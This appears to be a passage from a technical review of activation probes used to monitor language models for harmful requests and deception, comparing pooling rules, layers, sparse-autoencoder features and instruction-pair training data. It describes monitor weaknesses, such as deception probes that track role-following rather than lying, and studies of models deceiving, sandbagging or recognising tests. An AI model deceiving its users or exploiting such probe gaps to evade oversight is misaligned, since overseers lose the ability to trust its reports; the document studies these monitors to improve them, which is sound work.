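The effect of prompt format supports this explanation. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested last-token probes on four small chat models, once with the bare prompt and once with the markers that normally surround a user's message. Adding the markers raised the hit rate at a 1% false-alarm rate from 69.3% to 90.8%. Maximum pooling on bare prompts had a hit rate of 81.3%, which is higher than the last-token result without the markers but lower than the result with them.

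### Two harm directions in one layer

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, and researchers sometimes interpret that direction as the model's internal representation of harm. Llorente-Saguer examined whether different pooling rules produce the same direction.

For each of the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer fitted two directions using the same 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, prompt format and layer. One direction used the maximum of each activation over the prompt's tokens (max pooling), and the other used the activations at the last token. The two directions were 73° apart on average, where 0° means identical directions and 90° means no overlap. Two fitting methods applied to the same max-pooled activations gave directions only 9° apart, averaged over 12 models. A random direction was about 88° from the fitted one, so the directions from the two pooling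 rules overlap, but only slightly.

Both directions still detect harm well on activations pooled by the other rule. The max-pooled direction has an average AUROC of 0.990 on max-pooled activations and 0.983 on last-token ones. The last-token direction averages 0.991 on last-token activations and 0.940 on max-pooled ones.

Two probes can separate harmful from harmless prompts equally well even if their directions are nearly perpendicular. Suppose there are only two activations, both near 0 for harmless prompts and near 3 for harmful ones. A probe that reads only the first activation separates the classes perfectly, and so does a probe that reads only the second, although their directions are 90° apart.

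Llorente-Saguer also argues that, under any one pooling rule, the harm signal is concentrated along a single direction. Removing the difference between the class averages from the max-pooled activations and refitting lowered the average AUROC to 0.598. This is weaker evidence for a single direction than it looks, because the removal makes the class averages identical in every remaining direction. In the two-activation example, it would leave nothing to separate the classes, even though either activation alone was enough to separate them.

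In a second, more informative test, removing the last-token direction from last-token activations lowered the AUROC by 0.19 to 0.40, while removing it from max-pooled activations at the same layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.02. Max-pooled detection evidently doesn't depend on that direction.

A team that claims to have found "the" harm direction has found one direction that separates its harmful prompts from its harmless ones under its own pooling rule. Another team could publish a nearly perpendicular direction for the same model and layer, and both could report an AUROC of 0.99. The second team would have reproduced the detection result but not the claim that the first direction is the harm direction.

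The two directions may reflect different features. Arditi and others had used the same last-token construction to find a direction that controls whether a model refuses. Llorente-Saguer's measurements can't show whether the two directions represent one feature or separate ones. To find out, researchers would have to change the activations along each direction and observe what the model does.

### One layer or many

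The choice of layer hardly matters in three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer studied, because linear probes exceed an AUROC of 0.92 from the early layers onward. In the fourth, Qwen2.5, their AUROC drops below 0.80 across layers 2 to 20.

An alternative method keeps its AUROC above 0.95 in those layers. It scores a prompt by the angle between its activations and a reference direction, ignoring how large the activations are. At layer 22, which Llorente-Saguer selected on validation data, the better linear probe scores higher on the chat version of the model, with an AUROC of 0.988 compared with 0.966. A researcher who compared the two methods at a middle layer would have ranked the angle-based method first.

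Reading many layers avoids the need to pick one. *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B. The best probe had an average F1 of about 79 over seven benchmarks, roughly 4 points below the 83.4 of Qwen3Guard-4B, a guard model built on the same language model. The paper's full detector, SIREN, combines the layers and has an F1 of 86.7. Combining layers therefore seems to add about 8 points, enough to put the probe ahead of the guard model.

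The extra layers may not account for all of those 8 points, because SIREN also keeps only the activations with the largest probe weights and replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network. The selection seems to contribute little, since keeping every activation lowers F1 by 0.7 points or less on two smaller models. Weighting the layers by their validation scores adds 1.3 points over treating them equally, and a wider search over regularisation strengths changes F1 by less than 0.1. Jiao and colleagues don't report a linear classifier on all layers or a neural network on one, so it is unclear how much the extra layers contribute. Training on the training portions of the same seven benchmarks probably also helped SIREN against the guard model.

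The HERALD ablations allow a more direct comparison of features and method. HERALD fits a harm direction at each layer, measures how closely the last token's activations align with it, and classifies the prompt from how this alignment changes across layers. The table gives the average F1 after changing one thing at a time.

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERALD as published | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |
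| Direction from the difference between class averages | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Best single layer | 85.5 | 85.0 | 88.5 |
| Mean over tokens | 84.1 | 83.7 | 87.2 |
| First third of the layers only | 80.4 | 79.9 | 83.2 |
| No regularisation when fitting the directions | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Strongest rival probe | 82.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 |

Restricting HERALD to the first third of the layers lowers its score by about 6 points, while using the simpler way of estimating the direction lowers it by only 0.5 to 0.8. The layer restriction puts HERALD behind the rival probe on all three models, but few researchers would defend that restriction. Using the best single layer is more reasonable, and it reduces the score by 0.8 to 1.3 points, not much more than changing the estimator does.

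Regularisation, a setting within the method, has the largest effect. Without it, the estimated directions are unstable and F1 drops by at least 25 points. No competent researcher would report results from the unregularised version, so we can infer little about published rankings from this drop.

The choice of tokens changes which method scores higher in one comparison. On OLMo2, HERALD scores 89.3 and the strongest of four guard models scores 87.8, but HERALD would score only 87.2 if it used the mean over tokens.

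In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 that reads the activations of all layers, joined into one long list. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract information about weapons of mass destruction. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. Every version that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

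### Smoothing over long conversations

This probe must produce a score after every token so that the system can stop a reply midway. But the training labels apply only to whole exchanges, and a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to ordinary training. They replaced each token's score with the average of the latest 16 scores, so that one high-scoring word can't trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. Positions with low scores then count for little, so training doesn't penalise the probe for treating a harmless opening as harmless. Each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most.

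In operation, they used an exponential moving average instead:

ẑₜ = γzₜ + (1 − γ)ẑₜ₋₁.

The probe smooths scores differently in training and in use, and someone rebuilding it would need to know this. The method applied in use is more convenient because the system has to store only one number between tokens. It was not tried in training.

He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, rebuilt this probe on open models and changed its pooling rule. Their top-K rule averages the K highest window scores, so a harmful verdict needs support from several windows. In the crossword example, with three-word windows, the top three scores average 1.0 and the top five average −0.07, so the choice of K changes the verdict. They also added a penalty for uneven scores within harmless texts.

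The table compares the gains from these two changes with the gain from reading a different part of each layer. A layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which most probes read. The gains are in points of AUROC on the logarithmic scale that emphasises low false-alarm rates.

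| Test data and model | Attention or feed-forward output instead of the residual stream | Top-K instead of the earlier pooling | Penalty for uneven scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, Llama-3.1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Chemical, Qwen3 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Chemical, Gemma 2 | 10.9 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Biological, Llama-3.1 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 3.3 |
| Biological, Qwen3 | 3.6 | 16.9 | 2.8 |
| Biological, Gemma 2 | 2.4 | 12.3 | 1.8 |

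On the chemical data, the source of the activations matters three to nine times as much as the new pooling rule, but on the biological data the pooling rule matters more. Much of its advantage there comes from one in-house collection of conversations. On Qwen3, the complete new method beats the earlier probe by about 32 points on that collection and by 7 on the other biological test set. On the chemical data with Llama-3.1, the 2.0-point gain is smaller than the top-K score's standard deviation of 2.8.

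He and colleagues also varied the hyperparameters. Performance improved as K rose from 4 to 8, then fell at 16. It was best with a penalty strength of 0.01 and declined steadily as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.7. The setting that controls which windows the penalty covers made little difference. They ran these tests on the biological and chemical test sets and their default settings are the ones that did best, so selection bias may account for part of the new probe's lead.

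The new probe doesn't lead on their third group of datasets, which covers high-stakes conversations in general, such as those about medical or mental-health problems. Averaged over the group's six datasets, the published scores for attention pooling are 2.4 to 4.4 points higher than the new probe's on all three models. Even the plain mean beats the new probe on all three, although it trails by 26 points on the chemical data with Llama-3.1. He and colleagues suggest that this is because the definitions of high-stakes are looser and the texts are shorter, at about 300 tokens instead of 3,000. A harmful passage of a given length takes up ten times as much of the shorter text, so averaging dilutes it far less.

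## Sparse autoencoder features compared with raw activations

A concept such as violence usually changes many activations slightly, and each of those activations also responds to unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one concept, because a probe on such features might need fewer labelled examples or work better on unfamiliar text. Two detailed comparisons from 2025 differ on whether SAE features help.

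### How an SAE probe works

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns the activations h into features z, and a decoder, which turns the features back into approximate activations ĥ:

z = f(Wh + c) and ĥ = Dz + b.

Training adjusts W, c, D and b to bring ĥ close to h while keeping most features at zero. It needs no harm labels. The function f sets small values to zero, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the largest ones.

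Suppose there are two activations and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder takes the dot product of the activations with each direction. For h = (1.2, 1.6), the dot products are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. If f keeps only the largest, the decoder returns 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), which equals h, so one feature holds the information in both activations.

SAEs lose some of the information in activations, and a probe on SAE features can't use what is lost. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that 74% of one published deception probe's score on Qwen3-8B came from the part of the activations that the SAE didn't reproduce. The paper treats this as a boundary case, so the loss is probably smaller for most probes. Close reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in a test on artificial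 data, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features even though they explained about 71% of the variance.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built their SAE probes from the last token's activations. They ranked the features by the absolute difference between each feature's average values in the two classes of training texts. They then trained a logistic regression on the top k features, usually 16 or 128, with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to exactly zero.

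Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out that this ranking can mislead because features differ in scale. A feature that averages 40 on harmful texts and 38 on harmless ones ranks above one that averages 1 and 0, even if the second separates the classes far better. They used the ranking anyway because they kept 1,024 features, and Kantamneni and colleagues had found that correcting for scale helps only when fewer than 32 are kept.

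### Adding SAE probes to a set of methods

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 binary classification datasets. A few concern toxicity, hate speech or spam, but most cover tasks unrelated to harm, such as recognising front-page headlines or identifying a person's occupation. The main experiments used Gemma-2-9B and a public collection of SAEs for that model.

The baselines trained on raw activations were logistic regression, logistic regression on the data's main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, boosted trees and a small neural network. Each type was tuned using up to ten hyperparameter values.

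Their main test measures whether a researcher who already has these baselines would gain anything from SAE probes. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the highest validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates, picked again by validation AUROC, and recorded the test AUROC of that pick. The benefit of adding SAE probes is the second test score minus the first.

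This difference can be negative. If the best baseline has an AUROC of 0.91 on validation data and 0.90 on test data, and an SAE probe has 0.92 and 0.89, the researcher switches to the SAE probe and loses 0.01 in test AUROC.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. It is hard to judge the size of the losses from that average, because the difference is zero on the other 99 datasets. A loss of 0.01 on each of the 14 would lower the average by only about 0.001. However, Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probe had the lower average score.

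They had expected SAE features to be more useful under difficult conditions, so they tested four kinds:

| Condition | What they varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | SAE probes added to the set |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% of examples in one class | SAE probes added to the set |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
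| Shifted inputs | Eight datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

The noise and shifted-input conditions needed a direct comparison because their validation data no longer resembled the test data. SAE probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any amount of data, imbalance or noise. On shifted inputs, they often did worse than logistic regression. The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar, but the team didn't repeat the shifted-input test on that model.

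In one of the shifted datasets, the task was to detect the phrase "living room". A single SAE feature did this almost perfectly in English, but its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the team translated the test texts into French, because the feature represented the English phrase rather than the concept.

### Choices that favoured one side

Kantamneni and colleagues chose which SAEs and values of k to use by looking at test scores, which they acknowledge is a slight leak. This leak favours the SAE probes, which still performed worse, so it makes the negative result more credible. The benefit was probably small, since they based their choices on trends across all 113 datasets and didn't pick a separate SAE for each.

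They also broke ties in favour of SAE probes. With only a few training examples, most methods had perfect validation scores, so the procedure often picked an SAE probe without evidence that it was better.

Two other choices favoured the baselines. The team used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and an SAE probe might have done better at another layer. They also added several SAE probes to the set at once, which made it more likely that selection bias would rank a weak one first. They concede the second point, but it can't explain why the SAE probes also lost in direct comparisons.

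### SAE probes in a study of moderation

Tillman and Mossing (2025), researchers at OpenAI, reached a more favourable conclusion in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They trained probes on GPT-4o for four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, recognising the model's own wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

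Their SAE had about 512,000 features, with an average of 64 active per token. For each feature they took the maximum over all tokens, then kept the 1,000 features with the largest difference between class averages. They set a fixed threshold for every feature, so a monitor could compute those 1,000 without computing the rest.

They compared this probe with a linear probe on the last token's raw activations and with prompted probing. In prompted probing, the researcher appends a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, runs the model on the result, and trains a linear probe on the last token's activations. This requires extra computation for every text, whereas the other two probes reuse activations from the model's normal operation.

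Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of data, the SAE probe did about as well, and both generally beat the plain probe. Tillman and Mossing therefore recommend prompted probing when a developer can spare the extra computation, and SAE probes when the developer has the compute to train an SAE but not to run the model again. Combining the two methods did not substantially improve results.

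They also used GPT-4o as a prompted classifier, by comparing its scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This was a strong baseline, but every type of probe could beat it with enough training data. They put little effort into the wording of the prompt and did not let the model reason before answering, so its scores are probably too low. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model trained specifically for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

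### Why the two studies disagree

| | Kantamneni and colleagues | Tillman and Mossing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 113, mostly unrelated to harm | Harassment, violence, wrong answers, sentiment |
| Training examples | Up to 1,024 | Up to about 2,100 for moderation and 8,000 for the other tasks |
| Main SAE probe | Last token, 16 or 128 features | Maximum over all tokens, 1,000 features |
| Main raw probe | Last token | Last token |
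| Data used to tune the probes | Separate validation data | No separate validation set described |

The most important difference is probably pooling. Tillman and Mossing's SAE probe used features from the whole text, while their raw probe used only the last token's activations. The SAE probe did much worse when it was also limited to the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw activation across the text made the raw probe worse, which makes sense because a large SAE feature value can mean that a concept occurred somewhere in the text, while the maximum of a raw activation has no such interpretation.

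Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooling, partly to explain an earlier result from Anthropic. In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed raw-activation probes on synthetic data about biological weapons, but they max-pooled both the SAE features and the raw activations, which weakened the baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling for the raw activations instead.

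With last-token features, SAE probes beat the last-token baseline on 2.2% of the datasets. Maximum pooling raised this to 19.6%, but the share fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also use attention pooling. The paper describes the sample as 60 datasets, but its results table lists 46. The percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% is a difference of five datasets.

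The average scores in the same table are less favourable to SAEs than the win rates. The last-token baseline averages an AUROC of 0.934 and the attention probe 0.940, while the better of two SAE probes with maximum pooling averages only about 0.924.

On hate speech, however, the last-token baseline has an AUROC of 0.722 and the same SAE probe 0.788. Of the datasets in the table, this one most resembles Tillman and Mossing's harassment task, where a pooled SAE probe also beats a last-token probe. The attention probe beats both on hate speech, at 0.812. Tillman and Mossing didn't train an attention probe, so their recommendation of SAE probes may depend on the absence of that baseline. One hate-speech dataset on a different model isn't enough to establish this.

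The choice of task also affects how much pooling helps. Tillman and Mossing's moderation texts are often hundreds of tokens long, and the harmful part can be anywhere. On film reviews, their pooled SAE probe did worse than the last-token methods when data was scarce. They suggest that the last token already summarises the sentiment of a review and that the other tokens mostly add noise. Many of the 113 datasets contain only short texts, such as names and headlines, where pooling is less useful.

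Data size explains less, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit at any size up to 1,024. But they varied the size only for last-token probes, so the result might differ for pooled SAE probes.

Tuning is also unlikely to be the main reason. Tillman and Mossing tuned the regularisation of both probes. The best value of C, where a higher value means weaker regularisation, was 0.1 for SAE features and 0.001 for raw activations. They also tuned the number of SAE features, but this made little difference. For harassment, ten features were competitive when training data was plentiful.

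### Results since the two studies

The evidence is more consistent on unfamiliar text. When Tillman and Mossing trained on English and tested on other languages, SAE probes generalised worse than plain last-token probes, much as the "living room" feature did. When they trained on single messages and tested on conversations, the two methods performed more similarly.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. They reduced their research on SAEs partly for this reason. Their task is closer to what a monitor does than most of the tasks in the 113 datasets. However, the result isn't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects.

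The best pooling rule for SAE features is still uncertain. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports slightly better results with mean pooling than with maximum pooling on 35 tasks, including topic and language identification. Maximum pooling therefore isn't a safe default for every SAE probe, although this doesn't contradict the results on harassment, where a short passage can determine the label.

Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and concluded that pooling alone can't explain why classification results differ, since studies on both sides had examined it. Attributing the difference to any one cause would require an experiment that uses the same model, data, feature selection and classifier, which no one seems to have run. They propose comparing several SAEs and selection rules with raw-activation probes on fixed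 data splits, with the same number of labels and the same tuning budget. For a known target such as harassment, they recommend starting with a well-tuned probe on raw activations.

Prompted probing has held up better. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests it on malicious prompts from datasets that contributed no training examples, using probes that read many tokens. Across three models, appending a question raised the average AUROC of attention probes by 0.8 to 2.3 points and that of max-pooling probes by 0.4 to 4.5 points, so the benefit doesn't depend on reading only the last token. A suffix that offered the answers A and B without mentioning malicious intent worked almost as well, within 0.3 points on average. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the question format rather than the description of harm.

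## The prompts and examples used to train a probe

The exact wording of the appended question made little difference in prompted probing. Wording matters much more when researchers use instructions to create training examples, as they often do for probes that detect deception. They do this because natural examples of a model misleading its user are scarce and hard to label, while they can generate as many as they want by instructing a model to be dishonest.

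### How instruction pairs work

An instruction pair consists of an honest and a dishonest version of the same instruction. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues used one to build a deception probe, adapting the pair from earlier work by Zou and others. They instruct the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one version, and a dishonest person in the other. After each version, they place the same factual sentence, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it.

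The probe is a logistic regression trained on the activations at each token of the sentence to predict which instruction preceded it. Because the sentence is the same after each instruction, any difference in the activations must come from the instruction. Training excludes the last five tokens, which usually determine whether the statement is true. When applied to a real reply, the probe scores each token and averages the scores.

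In the original study, the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests of deception such as hiding insider trading, according to *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The study also reported a hit rate of at least 96% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it lowered the hit rate to 73.2%.

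Later versions of the probe also differ. Cooney and colleagues cut the last five words of each fact and trained only on the last five tokens of what remained, while Natarajan and colleagues trained on every token except the last five. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) used 306 pairs of examples and chose the layer using a separate dataset of deceptive answers.

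### An analysis of 2,000 probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which training decision affects performance most. They used different combinations of four factors, measured each probe's AUROC, and calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained.

| Factor | Options | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | The paper lists 57 | 70.6% |
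| Layer | 20, 25 or 31 | 2.7% |
| Training facts | 12 sets, one of them a control without facts | 2.5% |
| Token selection | Five rules, such as the first ten tokens | 0.6% |
| Residual | | 23.6% |

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, repeated this analysis on Llama 3.3 70B but ran its other experiments only on Gemma.

A small invented example shows what such a share means. Suppose a researcher trains probes with two instruction pairs at three layers and measures these AUROCs:

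| | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Pair B | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 |

For layers 20 and 25 alone, the four probes' scores average 0.78. Pair A averages 0.87 and pair B 0.69, so each is 0.09 from the overall average. Squaring that distance and counting it once per probe gives 4 × 0.09² = 0.0324. The squared distances of the individual scores from 0.78 add up to 0.0344, so the instruction pair explains 0.0324 / 0.0344, or 94%, of the variance. The same calculation for all three layers gives a very different result.

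| Source of variance | Layers 20 and 25 | All three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 94% | 19% |
| Layer | 5% | 71% |
| Residual | 1% | 10% |

The scores at layers 20 and 25 are the same in both calculations. The layer's share rises from 5% to 71% only because the researcher also tried a bad layer.

The real analysis covered three of Gemma's 42 layers, all between the middle and about three quarters of the way up. It supports fixing the layer within that range but can't show that the choice of layer is unimportant in general. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) found that the usual way of choosing a layer can pick one outside that range. When they rebuilt the instruction-pair probe on Llama 3.3 70B, they got layer 4 using validation data from the probe's own training set and layer 22 using a set of role-play dialogues.

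The 57 instruction pairs covered a wide range, including seven controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive, such as joking, which nobody would use to train a deception probe. If the controls were among the 2,000 probes, they probably increased the instruction pair's share. The small share for token selection is also specific to this setting, since pooling had large effects in other settings.

Shares of variance also exaggerate differences between factors, because variance is measured in squared units. The instruction pair's share is 26 times the layer's, but AUROC typically differs about five times as much between pairs as between layers. The residual, at 23.6%, is larger than the shares of layer, facts and tokens combined. It includes any interactions between factors, so one pair could work best at layer 20 and another at layer 31 without adding to the layer's 2.7% share.

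The paper describes the test data for this analysis as the evaluation datasets in a figure caption, but as the validation set in the description of the experiment. The validation set holds 50 texts from each of three evaluation datasets. The second description is more specific and probably right. If so, the 70.6% comes from 150 texts and three kinds of deception, although the paper tests its probes on ten datasets.

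### Picking the pair on validation data or on the test

Natarajan and colleagues then kept the layer, facts and token selection fixed and compared instruction pairs on the ten datasets. Using a single pair, chosen on the validation data, raised the average AUROC by 0.032 over the default pair. They also wrote 16 pairs for specific kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing whichever of these scored highest on each evaluation dataset raised the average by 0.108.

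The gains varied widely. In the table, MASK is a benchmark that pressures models to lie, and sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test.

| Dataset | Default pair | Best of 16 specific pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

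On the known facts, the default probe usually scores honest replies as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.626, so much of the gain on this dataset comes from getting the direction right.

The 0.108 gain uses a different pair for each dataset, but it also includes selection bias, because the team chose each pair by its test scores. The difference between 0.032 and 0.108 therefore doesn't measure what specialised probes add. To measure that, someone would have to choose a pair for each dataset on separate data and report the resulting AUROC.

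The smaller gain is uncertain too. One of the datasets, AI Liar, has only 54 texts. According to the paper, 50 of them were used only for validation, which leaves two honest and two deceptive texts for the test. Ranking one more of the four honest-deceptive pairs correctly would raise the AUROC on this dataset by 0.25 and the average over ten datasets by 0.025, nearly as much as the gain of 0.032.

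Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the rankings of the specialised probes were stable. They split each dataset in half, picked the best probe on one half and tested all 16 on the other, and they repeated this with ten different splits. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with the 6% expected by chance. Some pairs therefore suit some datasets better. They reported ranks for this check, not AUROC, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.108 would remain.

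It also requires labelled examples from the target dataset. A developer who has such examples can train a probe on them directly, and probes trained that way had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Specialised pairs are useful mainly when a developer can describe a kind of deception but has no examples of it.

A second experiment comes closer to that situation. The team generated an artificial dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception and tested every probe on it. The matching probe beat the default in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance. This is moderate evidence that a description can guide the choice. But the team produced the test replies by prompting a model to deceive or not, so they resemble the training examples more than unprompted deception does.

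In an independent test, however, Cooney and colleagues trained their version of the probe on the more varied data from this work, and its median balanced accuracy across models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest replies that the probe leaves unflagged. Their test covered many motives for lying, so it provides little evidence about a probe aimed at one of them.

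### What the training examples teach

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction pairs capture the intention to deceive rather than the content of the statement. The small share for training facts is weak evidence for this, because each fact appears once with each label and so can't help the probe separate the labels, regardless of what the probe learns from the instructions.

A probe meant to detect deception could instead learn whether a reply follows the model's instructions. Natarajan and colleagues describe a model playing a Boeing spokesperson who is told to protect the company's reputation. The default probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive, perhaps because telling the truth went against the role.

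Von Klinski and colleagues tested this explanation. They had models answer factual questions first as an ordinary assistant, which produced true replies, and then in a role such as a flat-earther, which produced false ones. In one test, each reply followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role. In a second test, both replies followed the role's prompt. A third test used sums where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for linear probes that differ mainly in their training examples.

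| Training examples | Replies after their own prompts | Both replies after the role's prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after "honest" and "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" and "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
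| True and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The role-play probe scores higher than the probe trained on plain true and false statements in the first test, but lower in the second. The probe trained with the default instruction pair scores below 0.5 when both replies follow the same prompt, which suggests that its earlier score of 0.862 came largely from detecting the role. The "untruthful" version scores much higher, but it also uses a different fitting method, so the one-word change may not be the reason.

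The last probe in the table is von Klinski and colleagues' own. Its training data include questions where the model is told to give the wrong answer, so that obeying means answering falsely. They designed it to pass the third test and don't regard its perfect score there as surprising. Its score of 0.976 with a shared prompt is better evidence, since its training data contain no such roles. Probes can also fail for reasons other than obedience. On Gemma 4, another probe scored almost perfectly on the third test and two similar ones, yet had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both replies followed the role's prompt.

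A probe's performance can also depend on whether its training examples show instructed or spontaneous deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with either an instruction to deceive or, for spontaneous deception, only an incentive. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.981 on other spontaneous cases and 0.999 on instructed ones. Probes trained on instructed deception had an AUROC of 0.918 on spontaneous cases, even with their best-performing combination of token positions.

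Identifying the kind of deception was harder. Probes trained on instructed examples recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. These results give reason to doubt that a probe trained on examples of a model told to deceive in a particular way will recognise the same kind of deception when it is spontaneous. However, Luikham studied only one model and used another language model to label the spontaneous replies.

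### Prompt choice and comparisons between models

Natarajan and colleagues' analysis used one model at a time, so it couldn't show whether different prompts rank models differently. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined this for probes that detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a probe uses the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and those on prompts that describe ordinary use.

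Noël wrote six evaluation prompts and six prompts that describe ordinary use, which gives 36 pairs, and wrapped them around identical task text. The score is the largest distance between the AUROC and 0.5 at any layer, measured on 400 test items. The table shows three pairs on four sizes of Qwen2.5. All three use the same evaluation prompt and differ only in the ordinary-use prompt.

| Ordinary-use prompt | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
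|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Application serving users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A different model ranks first with each prompt. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation between score and model size ranges from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative values. Two earlier studies disagreed about whether this kind of score rises or falls with model size, and both of their correlations lie within this range.

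With only four models per correlation, such a wide range could easily arise from noise. Noël therefore split the test items in half and recalculated the slope for each pair on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, so they depend consistently on the prompts and not just on which items were in the test. Two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also showed both positive and negative correlations.

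Differences between models account for 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores. This share also depends on the range tried, and is 3.2% for Qwen3 and 13.1% for OLMo-2. Adding test items barely helps, because the main problem is that the ranking of the models changes with the prompt. Noël estimates that a reliable ranking needs about nine prompt pairs if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. With the smaller differences measured on Qwen2.5, no number of pairs would be enough.

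These figures apply to the method of subtracting average activations on two sets of prompts, which researchers also use to find directions for refusal and truthfulness. With this method, two directions from the same prompt pair but different items were almost identical, while directions from different prompt pairs were about 68° apart. The figures don't transfer directly to harm detection, where many probes learn from labelled requests instead of contrasting instructions.

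Noël also tried 12 implementations that all fit a published description of the method but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to drop blank tokens. The choice of implementation explained 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component in that analysis.

One such detail caused an error in Noël's own project. Saving the prompts to a spreadsheet format and reloading them changed the invisible characters at the ends of lines, which altered the tokens and reversed the sign of a main result. The code now checks that the prompts are byte-for-byte identical before scoring them.

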